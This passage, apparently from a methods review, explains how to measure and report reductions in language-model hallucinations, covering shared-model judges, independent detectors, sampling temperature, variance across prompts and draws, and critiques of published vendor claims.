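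A simple baseline would show how much the reviewers contribute. The experimenter could add one fixed sentence, saying that the content may be fictional, to every answer from the first agent. If this improved the score about as much as two rounds of review, the score could not justify using the reviewers.

### Judges that share a model with the defence

In the 2026 study, the generator, both reviewers and the scoring agent all run on Llama 3.1, with different instructions and temperatures. Gosmar and Dahl point out that the scoring agent is outside the pipeline and can't influence the answers. But it could still miss the same errors as the reviewers. If a reviewer accepts an invented trial as plausible, the scoring agent may well do the same because it runs on the same model.

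Model judges may also favour text written by the same model, a bias called self-preference. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) lists self-preference and the judge's own hallucinations among the risks of using large models as judges.

Whether self-preference distorts a reduction depends on which model wrote the answers in each arm. If the same model wrote both the defended and the undefended answers, the scorer's preference for its own text may largely cancel out. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 wrote the first answers, and GPT-4o rewrote them twice and did the scoring. Any preference GPT-4o has for its own text would therefore have favoured the defended answers. The study doesn't measure this effect, but it was probably minor compared with how directly the score rewards disclaimers.

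The scoring prompt also named the three agents, so the judge could tell which answers had been through review. Hiding the names and scoring each answer separately would have been an easy improvement.

Using a judge from another model family avoids the most obvious overlap with the defence. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which generates exam questions about data series such as heart traces, goes further and combines the verdicts of several models, so that one model's preferences carry less weight. But combining verdicts can't remove a mistake that most of the judges share, as with the models that chose the same wrong answers on Colombian law.

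### Breaking the link

Indukuri and Agrawal say their highest priority is to check the saved outputs with an independent detector based on natural language inference. Such a detector uses a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Oukelmoun and colleagues describe a detector of this kind, HallDetect. A small language model first splits the output into single claims, copying the wording so that it doesn't correct any mistakes. The system then cuts the source into at most 31 pieces, at five scales, and a separate classifier compares each claim with each piece. A claim's score is the strongest support from any piece minus the strongest contradiction from any piece. If any claim scores zero or below, the system flags the whole output.

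For a résumé, the source would be the original role and the output would be the rewritten one. HallDetect has no list of cloud services, so it wouldn't miss a lone SageMaker for the reason H2 does. The classifier should find little support for the claim in the original role and score it near zero.

HallDetect beat other detectors with a similar computing budget on three of four benchmarks, but it would need testing on résumés. A good rewrite changes the wording and emphasis, and the classifier might treat a fair rewording as unsupported. It flags an entire output if it finds one unsupported claim, so a long résumé is more likely to be flagged by mistake.

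Even a separately built detector may tend to miss the same hard errors as the filter. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a detector that caught 92% of one kind of error on trivia questions and 58% of another, at a setting that allowed up to 30% false alarms. Suppose a filter had the same two catch rates, the two kinds of error were equally common, and the filter and detector worked independently within each kind. The true reduction in errors would be 75%, and the measured reduction would be about 79%. This overstatement is much smaller than with shared code, where the measured reduction would be 100%.

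Human reading is the most direct check. Each condition in the résumé study has 42 roles, so one person could compare every rewrite with its original and list the cloud services that the original doesn't support. Doing this for the undefended rewrites would show what share of those unsupported services H2 detects, and so roughly what share the filter would catch.

The defended rewrites need to be read too. In the full system, the prompt rules act before the filter, and a model told to be careful may add one foreign service where it would otherwise have added eleven. The function tends to miss single services, so its sensitivity on undefended text could overstate its sensitivity on defended text.

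Planting errors is an easier way to measure coupling. Suppose someone inserts 100 foreign services into clean rewrites and runs the filter and the detector separately. If the filter catches 70, the detector catches 80, and both catch the same 68, then the filter's true reduction on the planted errors is 70%, but the detector would have measured 68/80, or 85%. If the two were independent, they would share only about 56 catches.

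Someone who hasn't seen the study's list of 257 services should choose the errors for this test. If the planted services come from that list, the test will mainly confirm that the function recognises services on its own list. The errors should include lone services and additions from a vendor already in the role. Even then, planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Oukelmoun and colleagues rejected one benchmark partly because its artificial errors don't fully resemble those that language models make, though they kept another with altered summaries as a stress test. Planted errors also can't test prompt rules.

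When a reference list goes into the prompt, such as L1's release dates, the experimenter can include only half of it and have the detector count anachronisms separately for each half. If anachronisms fall only for the technologies named in the prompt, the model is avoiding particular words. If they fall for both halves, it is probably following the general instruction about dates. Dubanowska and colleagues similarly recommend tuning detectors on one dataset and evaluating them on another, even if the method supposedly needs no training.

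### When one rule can do both jobs

A developer might reply that sharing a rule is harmless if the rule defines the error completely. The invented packages that Spracklen and colleagues counted are an example. A coding assistant could look up every package name in the public repository and block any it didn't find. A detector that did the same lookup would then correctly report zero invented packages. Using a less accurate detector for the sake of independence would only add mistakes.

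This reply is correct for errors of that kind. A complete rule gives the developer a guarantee, which is better than a measurement, and the developer then only has to check that the code works. But the guarantee covers only the condition in the rule. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the lookup will find it, and the filter and the detector will both pass a malicious package.

Most of the résumé rules don't define their errors this fully. Indukuri and Agrawal describe one error as the loss of a candidate's most distinctive achievements, which models fold into generic summaries. L3 guarantees only that a role won't lose more than one bullet point. H3 is a good test of that guarantee, but it would miss a rewrite that kept all eight bullet points and made every one generic. Release dates come closer to a full definition of an anachronism, but only for the technologies in the table.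 The cloud rule is the least complete, since a list of vendors can't establish which services a candidate has used.

Narrow definitions are still a good idea. Dubanowska and colleagues argue that detection research should focus on specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination, because it is hard to build a detector for something without a precise definition. A developer who uses a narrow definition has to make an equally narrow claim. "The filter leaves no new cloud vendor that our rules recognise" is true by construction and may be useful to a customer. To claim that "the system eliminates invented cloud experience", the developer needs a detector that can recognise invented experience that the filter missed.

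## Temperature and repeated sampling

Even with an independent detector, the measured reduction depends on the temperature used in the tests and on how many times each prompt is run. Many developers test at temperature 0 because the results are easier to repeat. But a model can repeat the same false statement every time, and with only one run per prompt, developers can't tell how much of a change in the error count is due to chance.

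### What temperature changes

A model gives every possible next word a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If word *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores, and raising it narrows them. At a low temperature, the most likely word therefore gets almost all the probability. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the system picks the word with the highest score instead.

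Suppose a model is rewriting an engineer's role for a job advertisement that asks for AWS, but the engineer used only Google's cloud. The next word will be "AWS" (score 2), "Google" (score 1) or "Azure" (score 0), and only "Google" is true. Suppose also that a prompt rule against inventing experience swaps the scores of "AWS" and "Google". The last two columns show the chance of a wrong word without and with the rule.

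| Temperature | AWS | Google | Azure | Wrong word, no rule | Wrong word, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 88.3% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 75.5% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 69.3% | 49.4% |

In this example, lowering the temperature makes the error more likely without the rule and less likely with it. Temperature never changes which word has the highest score, so at 0 the model always picks that word, whether or not it is correct. An experimenter who tests the rule at only one temperature would miss this interaction.

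Real text involves hundreds of such choices, and one unlikely word can make the rest of the answer wrong. Very high temperatures therefore cause errors, as the package study found at temperatures well above 1. The effect between 0 and 1, where most systems run, is harder to predict.

### Variation at temperature 0

In theory, a model at temperature 0 gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that hosted models' answers still vary.

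The cause is that a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Thinking Machines, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's website, explains that the outputs of hosted models vary mainly because the server's load varies. The server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size can change how it groups the additions. If two words have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new word.

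Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-editing models, gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. It adds that software designed to give the same result at any batch size made every run match, with an overhead of about 34%. Someone running an open model can choose to use such software, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

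A count from one run at temperature 0 is therefore still a sample. In the résumé ablation, the four configurations that added layers to the prompt rules had 3, 2, 4 and 3 incidents. Rerunning one of them would show how much the count varies between identical runs, and would take only about 42 model calls.

Some hosted models don't let users set the temperature. OpenAI's first reasoning models, beginning with o1 in 2024, fixed it at 1. Providers can change the settings they accept with each release, so a tester should check the documentation for the exact model version. It also helps to send one prompt 20 times at each end of the range, because a setting can have no effect without producing an error message. Other settings can be limited too. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for up to five candidate words at each position, but it returned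 only one.

If the provider fixes the temperature, a tester can still draw repeated answers at that setting. They can also vary the amount of reasoning, the wording of the prompt or the order of the documents in it. These tests don't replace varying the temperature, but they show how much the error rate changes under conditions that users will meet. To study temperature itself, the tester needs a model that lets them set it, such as an open one.

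### More draws or more prompts

Error counts vary for two reasons: some prompts are harder than others, and the same prompt can give different results on different draws. If an experimenter runs *n* prompts *K* times each, then

variance of the mean = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / *K*) / *n*

The between-prompt variance measures how much the prompts differ in their true error rates. The within-prompt variance measures how much results differ between draws from the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Extra draws reduce only the within-prompt variance, while extra prompts reduce both.

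The next table shows three systems that each make an error in 20% of outputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, a prompt with error rate *p* has a within-prompt variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The last three columns give the standard error, in percentage points, which is the typical distance between the measured and true error rates.

| How the errors are spread | Between-prompt variance | Within-prompt variance | 25 prompts, 1 draw each | 25 prompts, 10 draws each | 250 prompts, 1 draw each |
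|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 20% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Half the prompts fail 40% of the time, the rest never | 0.04 | 0.12 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| A fifth of the prompts always fail, the rest never | 0.16 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |

In the top row, ten draws from each prompt are as good as ten times as many prompts. In the bottom row, the extra draws return the same results, so only new prompts help. With one draw per prompt, the three systems look alike, so the experimenter can't tell which situation applies.

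Two or more draws per prompt are enough to estimate both the within-prompt and between-prompt variance. The experimenter estimates the within-prompt variance by calculating the variance among the scores of each prompt's *K* draws, then averaging across prompts. Subtracting 1/*K* of that estimate from the variance of the prompts' average scores estimates the between-prompt variance.

For a fixed number of outputs, new prompts are always at least as good as extra draws. Extra draws are worthwhile when prompts are expensive, for example because a doctor has to check each one. If preparing a prompt costs *c* times as much as generating and grading one output, the most efficient number of draws is

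*K* = √(*c* × within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)

In the middle row, the within-prompt variance is three times the between-prompt variance. If a new prompt costs 12 times as much as an output, six draws per prompt is best.

The same calculation works for comparing a defended system with an undefended one. If both receive the same prompts, the experimenter can apply it to the difference in errors on each prompt. A prompt that is equally hard for both systems then adds nothing to the between-prompt variance.

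Researchers who draw repeated answers must also decide which ones to grade. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 100 legal problems, each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They used temperature 0, but answers had often varied in early tests, so they drew ten for each query. Two lawyers then checked only the most frequent answer against the law. In 54% of the 900 cases, the model's summary of the law contained a hallucination.

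Grading only the most frequent answer makes the result depend less on chance, but it measures a system that takes a vote, while a person using a chatbot gets a single draw. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote among nine draws is right 73% of the time, so grading only the vote would understate the errors users see. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time, and grading it would overstate those errors. Unless the product itself takes a vote, the experimenter should grade every draw or one chosen at random.

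### Whether a lower temperature prevents hallucinations

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short clinical cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test or medical condition. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail. They tested each model under three conditions: default settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and temperature 0.

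The prompt cut the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, improved from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that temperature had no effect, but with 1,800 of the 5,400 outputs in each condition, an average effect close to the prompt's 22 points would probably have been detected. The result is also plausible because the made-up detail is in the case itself. A model's most likely response may be to discuss that detail as if it were real, and at temperature 0 the model always gives its most likely response.

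Omar and colleagues didn't combine the prompt with temperature 0, so a developer who already uses such a prompt can't tell from this experiment whether lowering the temperature would also help. It might, because the prompt may have changed the model's most likely response, as the rule did in the cloud example. Adding this condition, with another 1,800 outputs, would have completed the design and allowed them to measure the interaction.

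Other evidence shows that confident errors tend to persist when the temperature changes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several open models 22,267 factual questions at temperature 0. They classed a wrong answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. They then took 1,000 confident errors from two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

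| Temperature | Error repeated, Mistral | Error repeated, Qwen | Correct answer appeared, Mistral | Correct answer appeared, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

At a temperature of 1.0, the models repeated the original error much less often, but they rarely gave the right answer. Most of the variation was between different wrong answers. Restricting the models to their more probable words at temperature 0.7 changed the figures by less than one percentage point.

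Some of this repetition follows from how Huang and colleagues chose the errors, since an answer with very high probability leaves little probability for alternatives. They describe the repetition figures as a share of errors in one place and a share of generated answers in another. The share of errors seems more likely, because a three-token answer with an average probability of 0.95 should recur in at least 86% of draws at temperature 1.0, far more than the 44% and 50% in the table.

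Curran and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. The more often an answer recurred among the ten draws, the less likely it was to contain a hallucination. The rank correlation was −0.89 (−1 would mean that the rate fell at every step), and −0.60 for GPT-4o alone. But this correlation uses average hallucination rates for answers grouped by how often they recurred, so it can be strong even if many individual answers break the pattern. Curran and colleagues also matched answers word for word, so a harmless rewording counted as a different answer.

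The two findings are compatible because Curran and colleagues included answers that the models were unsure about, while Huang and colleagues looked only at confident ones. Disagreement between draws is a reasonable sign that an answer may be wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it's right. When Huang and colleagues used agreement to separate confident errors from confident correct answers, the AUC was 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen, barely better than guessing.

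A defence that resamples and takes a vote should therefore remove errors that appear in only some samples, but not those that the model makes nearly every time. Reporting how often each original error recurs would show how many of the errors such a defence could remove.

### The temperature trend in the résumé study

Indukuri and Agrawal claim that the prompt rules weaken at higher temperatures. As evidence, they cite the number of anachronisms under the full defence, which was 1 at temperature 0, 1 at 0.3, 2 at 0.7 and 4 at 1.0. They call this the most interpretable result of the temperature experiment because they consider the detector independent of the defence.

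The numbers are too small to support the claim. If temperature made no difference, each of the five anachronisms found at temperatures 0 and 1.0 would be equally likely to occur at either setting, like five coin tosses. A split of four to one or worse happens in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes, so chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time (*p* ≈ 0.38). With one anachronism at temperature 0, at least eight would be needed at temperature 1.0 to bring the *p*-value below the usual 0.05.

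Including the intermediate temperatures strengthens the evidence a little. An exact test for a steady trend across all four counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.14. Both tests treat the anachronisms as independent, so they would overstate the evidence if one résumé had produced several of them.

Without the defence, the total error rate fell as the temperature rose, from 2.48 incidents per résumé at temperature 0 to 1.80 at 1.0, because the model added fewer foreign cloud terms. Indukuri and Agrawal are cautious about this decline because the standard deviation was larger than the mean in every undefended batch. The standard error of the mean is more than 0.7 at both temperatures, about as large as the 0.68 drop. They should have been just as cautious about the rise in anachronisms under the defence, because that rise consists of three incidents.

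The falling baseline also lowers the published reductions, which decline from 95.2% at temperature 0 to 86.7% at 1.0. If the undefended count had stayed at 62, the six incidents remaining at temperature 1.0 would have meant a 90.3% reduction. Over 40% of the apparent decline therefore comes from the undefended system making fewer errors.

In the three-word example, a higher temperature produces fewer errors without the prompt rules and more errors with them. An undefended model may be most likely to choose keywords from the job advertisement, so a higher temperature sometimes leads it to choose other words. A model that follows the prompt rules may be most likely to stay with the résumé, so a higher temperature sometimes leads it to break the rules. This explanation is plausible, but the results are also consistent with temperature having no effect on either system.

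GPT-4.1-nano added vector databases to the bank analyst's résumé at temperature 1.0 but not at 0. This compares only one sample at each temperature, and a second sample at 1.0 might also have left them out. Indukuri and Agrawal fixed the random seed for reproducibility, which may help others repeat their run but can't show how much the results would change with another seed.

A better test would run all 25 résumés ten times at temperatures 0 and 1.0, with and without the prompt rules. This would take roughly 1,700 calls, at about 42 per batch. If the true rates with the prompt rules matched the published rates for the full defence, about 10 anachronisms would get through at temperature 0 and 40 at 1.0. That difference would be convincing if it were spread over many résumés. If three or four résumés accounted for nearly all of it, the next step would be to write more résumés, because rerunning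 the same ones would only give more precise rates for those few.

### Setting the detector's temperature separately

Some detectors ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign of hallucination. Semantic entropy, a common measure of this disagreement, groups the answers by meaning and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers share one meaning and the other three share another, the entropy is about 0.61. If all ten share the same meaning, it is 0, even if they are all wrong.

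Temperature affects how often repeated answers agree, and therefore how often the detector raises an alarm. In the three-word example without the prompt rule, the model's most likely word is the false "AWS". A detector that draws the word ten times and raises an alarm unless all the draws match would never raise one at temperature 0, but would do so about 76% of the time at 0.5 and about 98% at 1.0. With the prompt rule, the most likely word is the true "Google", but the detector would raise alarms just as often because it responds only to the spread of the probabilities.

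Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, measured this effect on Mistral-7B, an open model. Their detector draws ten answers and uses the model's internal activations to estimate how many different meanings the answers contain. They compared it with several alternatives, including asking the model whether its own answer is wrong. The figures are AUCs averaged over four question-answering datasets. The detector's own figures use the best of four variants at each temperature.

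| Sampling temperature | Wang and colleagues' detector | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| 2.0 | 0.644 | 0.664 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the answers are probably too similar to reveal much, and at 2.0 they may start to vary even on questions the model can answer correctly. At both extremes, asking the model to judge its own answer worked better than any of the sampling methods. The labels came from ROUGE, which often marks correct answers as wrong, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

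There may be no single best temperature for detection. Pawar and colleagues tested classifiers that combine semantic entropy or similar measures with word probabilities. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the average AUC fell from 0.700 at temperature 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2, slightly worse than guessing. On HotpotQA, the same increase in temperature raised it from 0.634 to 0.706. Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so some of the difference may be noise. They also found that for 39% to 99% of hallucinated queries, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning, which makes semantic entropy zero.

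Using the same temperature setting to generate the answers and to draw the detector's samples can badly distort a test of temperature. Lowering it to 0 will make nearly all the disagreement among the samples disappear. A detector based on disagreement will then flag almost no hallucinations, and temperature 0 will look like an excellent defence even if the answers are no more accurate than before.

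The experimenter should generate the answers under test at the temperature being studied, and draw the detector's samples separately at one fixed temperature. The experimenter can choose that fixed temperature using a small labelled set that isn't part of the test. The detector's samples should come from the same model with the same prompt in every cell. If the defended cells sample with the prompt rules and the baseline cells without them, the rules may make the samples agree more often without making the answers more accurate.

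Even with fixed settings, each temperature needs its own human-labelled sample, just as each arm of a defence test does. The four detectors in the résumé study avoid the sampling problem because they apply fixed rules to a finished rewrite and have no temperature to set. However, a higher temperature in the writing model could still produce wording that their rules don't cover.

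## Stating the size of a reduction

Even with reliable error rates for both systems, an experimenter has to choose how to report the change. They can describe a fall from 2% to 1% as "50% fewer errors" or "one fewer error in every hundred answers", and readers will interpret these claims quite differently.

### Three measures of one change

If a defence cuts the error rate from 40% to 20%, the absolute reduction is the difference between the rates, 20 percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline rate, or 50%. The odds of an error are the number of wrong outputs for each correct one, which is 40/60 (0.667) without the defence and 20/80 (0.25) with it. The odds ratio is the odds with the defence divided by the odds without it, or 0.375. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

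The next table adds a second invented system, whose rate falls from 2% to 1%. The relative reduction is the same, but the defence prevents only a twentieth as many errors.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without and with the defence | 40% → 20% | 2% → 1% |
| Absolute reduction | 20 points | 1 point |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Odds ratio | 0.375 | 0.495 |
| Errors avoided per 1,000 outputs | 200 | 10 |

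The absolute reduction is the one to use when deciding whether a defence is worth its cost. If a reviewing model adds 2 cents to the cost of each output, the first developer pays 10 cents for each error avoided and the second pays $2.

The relative reduction is more useful for predicting results elsewhere. A filter that catches half of all errors on difficult prompts may well catch about half on ordinary ones, where the absolute reduction would be much smaller. This prediction is reliable only if the mix of errors is similar for both sets of prompts. The relative change also depends on which outcome the experimenter counts. In the second system, errors fell by 50%, but correct outputs rose by only about 1%, from 98% to 99%.

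The odds ratio avoids that problem, because counting correct outputs instead of errors simply inverts it (0.495 becomes 2.02). Standard statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes also usually estimate it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend a related family of models, which can also estimate how hard each test item is. But people misread odds ratios. A value of 0.375 looks like a 62.5% fall in errors, even though the error rate has fallen by only 50%. The discrepancy is small when errors are rare, as in the second system.

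Reports should always print both rates so that readers can calculate all three measures. "50% fewer errors" on its own could describe either of the two systems.

### Choosing the denominator

In the résumé study, GPT-4.1-nano produced 62 incidents without the defence at temperature 0. That is 2.48 per résumé, 1.48 for each of the 42 roles, or 0.33 for each of the 188 original bullet points. The relative reduction is 95.2% in each case, because the defence doesn't change the number of résumés, roles or original bullet points. The absolute reduction ranges from 2.36 incidents per résumé to 0.31 per original bullet point.

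A defence that changes how many claims a model makes can change the relative reduction in errors per claim. Suppose a model makes 10 wrong claims out of 100, and a new prompt leads it to add 100 safe, obvious ones. The error rate per claim halves, from 10% to 5%, although every wrong claim is still there. The error rate per response has the opposite weakness, because it can fall when answers get shorter and have fewer chances to contain an error.

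Questions with one short answer have at least three possible denominators. The table applies them to the two OpenAI models from the discussion of abstention. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%.

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% | 65% |
| Questions answered | 76% | 54% | 29% |
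| Questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% | 66% |

The rate calculated with the last denominator measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so it can be misleading as an error rate. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention would score 90%, while one with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 abstentions would score 50%, despite making over four times as many errors.

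An average per document can also hide how unevenly the errors fall. The published mean and standard deviation for the 62 résumé incidents imply that at least one résumé had nine or more. The spread is about what we would see if seven or eight résumés had roughly eight incidents each and the rest had none. In that case, most résumés would have had nothing for the defence to fix. Reporting the share of documents with at least one error alongside the mean would show whether this was so.

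### Testing the difference on the same items

If both arms receive the same inputs, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores on the same items. If each system's rate has a standard error of 3 points and *r* is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 4.2.

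For yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two systems differ. If the defence had no effect, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either system. When the small coding model explained its tasks before writing code, it failed 17 problems that it had previously solved and solved about 5 that it had previously failed. If the explanations made no difference, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.017. Comparing the two success rates, 61.6% and 54.3%, as if they came from unrelated sets of problems gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, which could have led someone to report no significant loss of quality.

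Incident counts need another method, because a résumé can have any number of incidents. One option is the bootstrap, which resamples whole documents. For the résumé study, a program would draw 25 résumés at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and take each one's incident counts from both arms. It would calculate the reduction, then repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results would form the interval.

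The program has to draw whole résumés because incidents come in clusters. If all 62 incidents were independent, the standard error of the undefended rate would be about 0.31 per résumé. The published standard deviation gives 0.77, almost two and a half times as much. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

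Experimenters don't have to program any of this themselves. *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone Python library that uses decades-old methods for paired and clustered comparisons. Indukuri and Agrawal have released their raw data, so anyone could run a paired analysis of their results.

### Intervals for small, uneven samples

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. This approximation is poor with 25 résumés and mostly zero counts. Indukuri and Agrawal report 0.12 ± 0.13 incidents per résumé for the full defence, an interval that begins below zero. They report 0.00 ± 0.00 for the prompt rules alone, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

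Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that both failures are typical of small tests. By their formula, a yes-or-no test with 25 items produces a negative lower limit whenever the observed rate is above zero but below about 13%. They also simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. The supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer items.

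When counts are skewed, a sample may miss the few résumés with many incidents. Both the mean and the standard deviation will then be too low, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true value.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval for a share of documents. The published standard deviation implies that the three incidents under the full defence were in three different résumés, so 3 of the 25 had a detected error. The Wilson interval for that share is 4% to 30%, so the true share could plausibly be more than twice the observed 12%.

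The bootstrap does not solve the problem of a small sample either, and its intervals were also too narrow in the simulations. In the résumé study, about 4% of the resamples would contain none of the three affected résumés and would show a reduction of 100%. The 95% interval would therefore extend to 100%, even though the defended system did make errors.

Miller recommends normal-theory intervals and regards the bootstrap as unnecessary in most cases, but that advice assumes many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the same intervals for tests with thousands of items. The two papers therefore differ mainly on tests of intermediate size, and a test with 25 documents is much smaller than those.

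A relative reduction also needs its own interval. If *R* is the defended rate divided by the baseline rate, a common approximation is

*s* = √((SE_defended / rate_defended)² + (SE_baseline / rate_baseline)²)

and the interval for *R* runs from *R* × exp(−1.96*s*) to *R* × exp(1.96*s*). Subtracting each end from 1 gives the interval for the reduction. For the published 95.2%, this comes to about 83% to 99%. At temperature 1.0, where the published reduction is 86.7%, it is about 62% to 95%. These figures treat the two arms as unrelated, and with so few defended incidents they are rough. They are still more informative than a percentage with one decimal place and no interval.

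### Developers' published claims

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were "roughly 60%" lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The result held on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI again used a grading model with web access and counted errors both per claim and per response.

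This is better than most such claims, but it is incomplete. The baseline is a previous model, which is a fair choice for existing users, but other tables in the card list three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant and the discussion of hallucinations doesn't specify which one it refers to. The 60% figure could refer to claims, responses or both. OpenAI calls the improvement statistically significant, but the accompanying text gives no interval, number of prompts or grader error rate.

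The flagged conversations may favour the new model. Suppose two models each fail 10% of questions, independently of each other. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first would fail almost every time and the second about 10% of the time, so the second would seem to fail about 90% less often. OpenAI says only that the flagged conversations came from "prior models". If GPT-5.5 Instant was one of them, some of the reduction on that set comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. The similar result on the other two sets suggests that the choice of prompts doesn't explain the whole reduction.

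Answer length could also affect the size of the reduction. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters and GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length but describes no such adjustment for hallucinations. If the new model also gave shorter answers to the hallucination prompts, its rate per response would have fallen even with the same accuracy per claim, so the rate per claim is safer evidence here.

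According to The Verge (2026), OpenAI said at the release of GPT-5.5 Instant that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. The decimals suggest more precision than any normal test could provide. Even if errors were independent, measuring a 52.5% reduction to within half a percentage point would take more than 100,000 wrong claims from the older model.

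Each release also becomes the baseline for the next. VentureBeat reported a 26.8% cut for GPT-5.3 Instant. Compounding that with the 52.5% and 60% cuts would give a fall of about 86% over three releases, but that figure is valid only if all three tests used the same prompts, grader and denominator. Elsewhere in the August card, OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

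The earlier release used as the baseline can affect a reported reduction as much as the denominator does. According to AIGazine, OpenAI's tests found errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims, 1.5% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's and 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The shares of responses with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. A developer could therefore accurately report GPT-5.2's reduction as 47% by claims or 34% by responses against GPT-5.1, or as 27% by claims or 21% by responses against GPT-5.

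### An independent test of vendors' claims

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested claims that gave no error rate. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations from its research tool, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in one of the company's tools. Neither company published evidence. The LexisNexis claim could be true if it meant only that every link leads to a real document, but a tool that cited the same famous case in answer to every question could also meet that standard.

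The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They wrote or adapted most of their 202 questions and publicly registered the full set before running the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4%.

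Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports 43% for GPT-4 without access to legal documents, a figure taken from the study's chart. Retrieval tools can therefore be a real improvement and still have hallucination rates well above zero.

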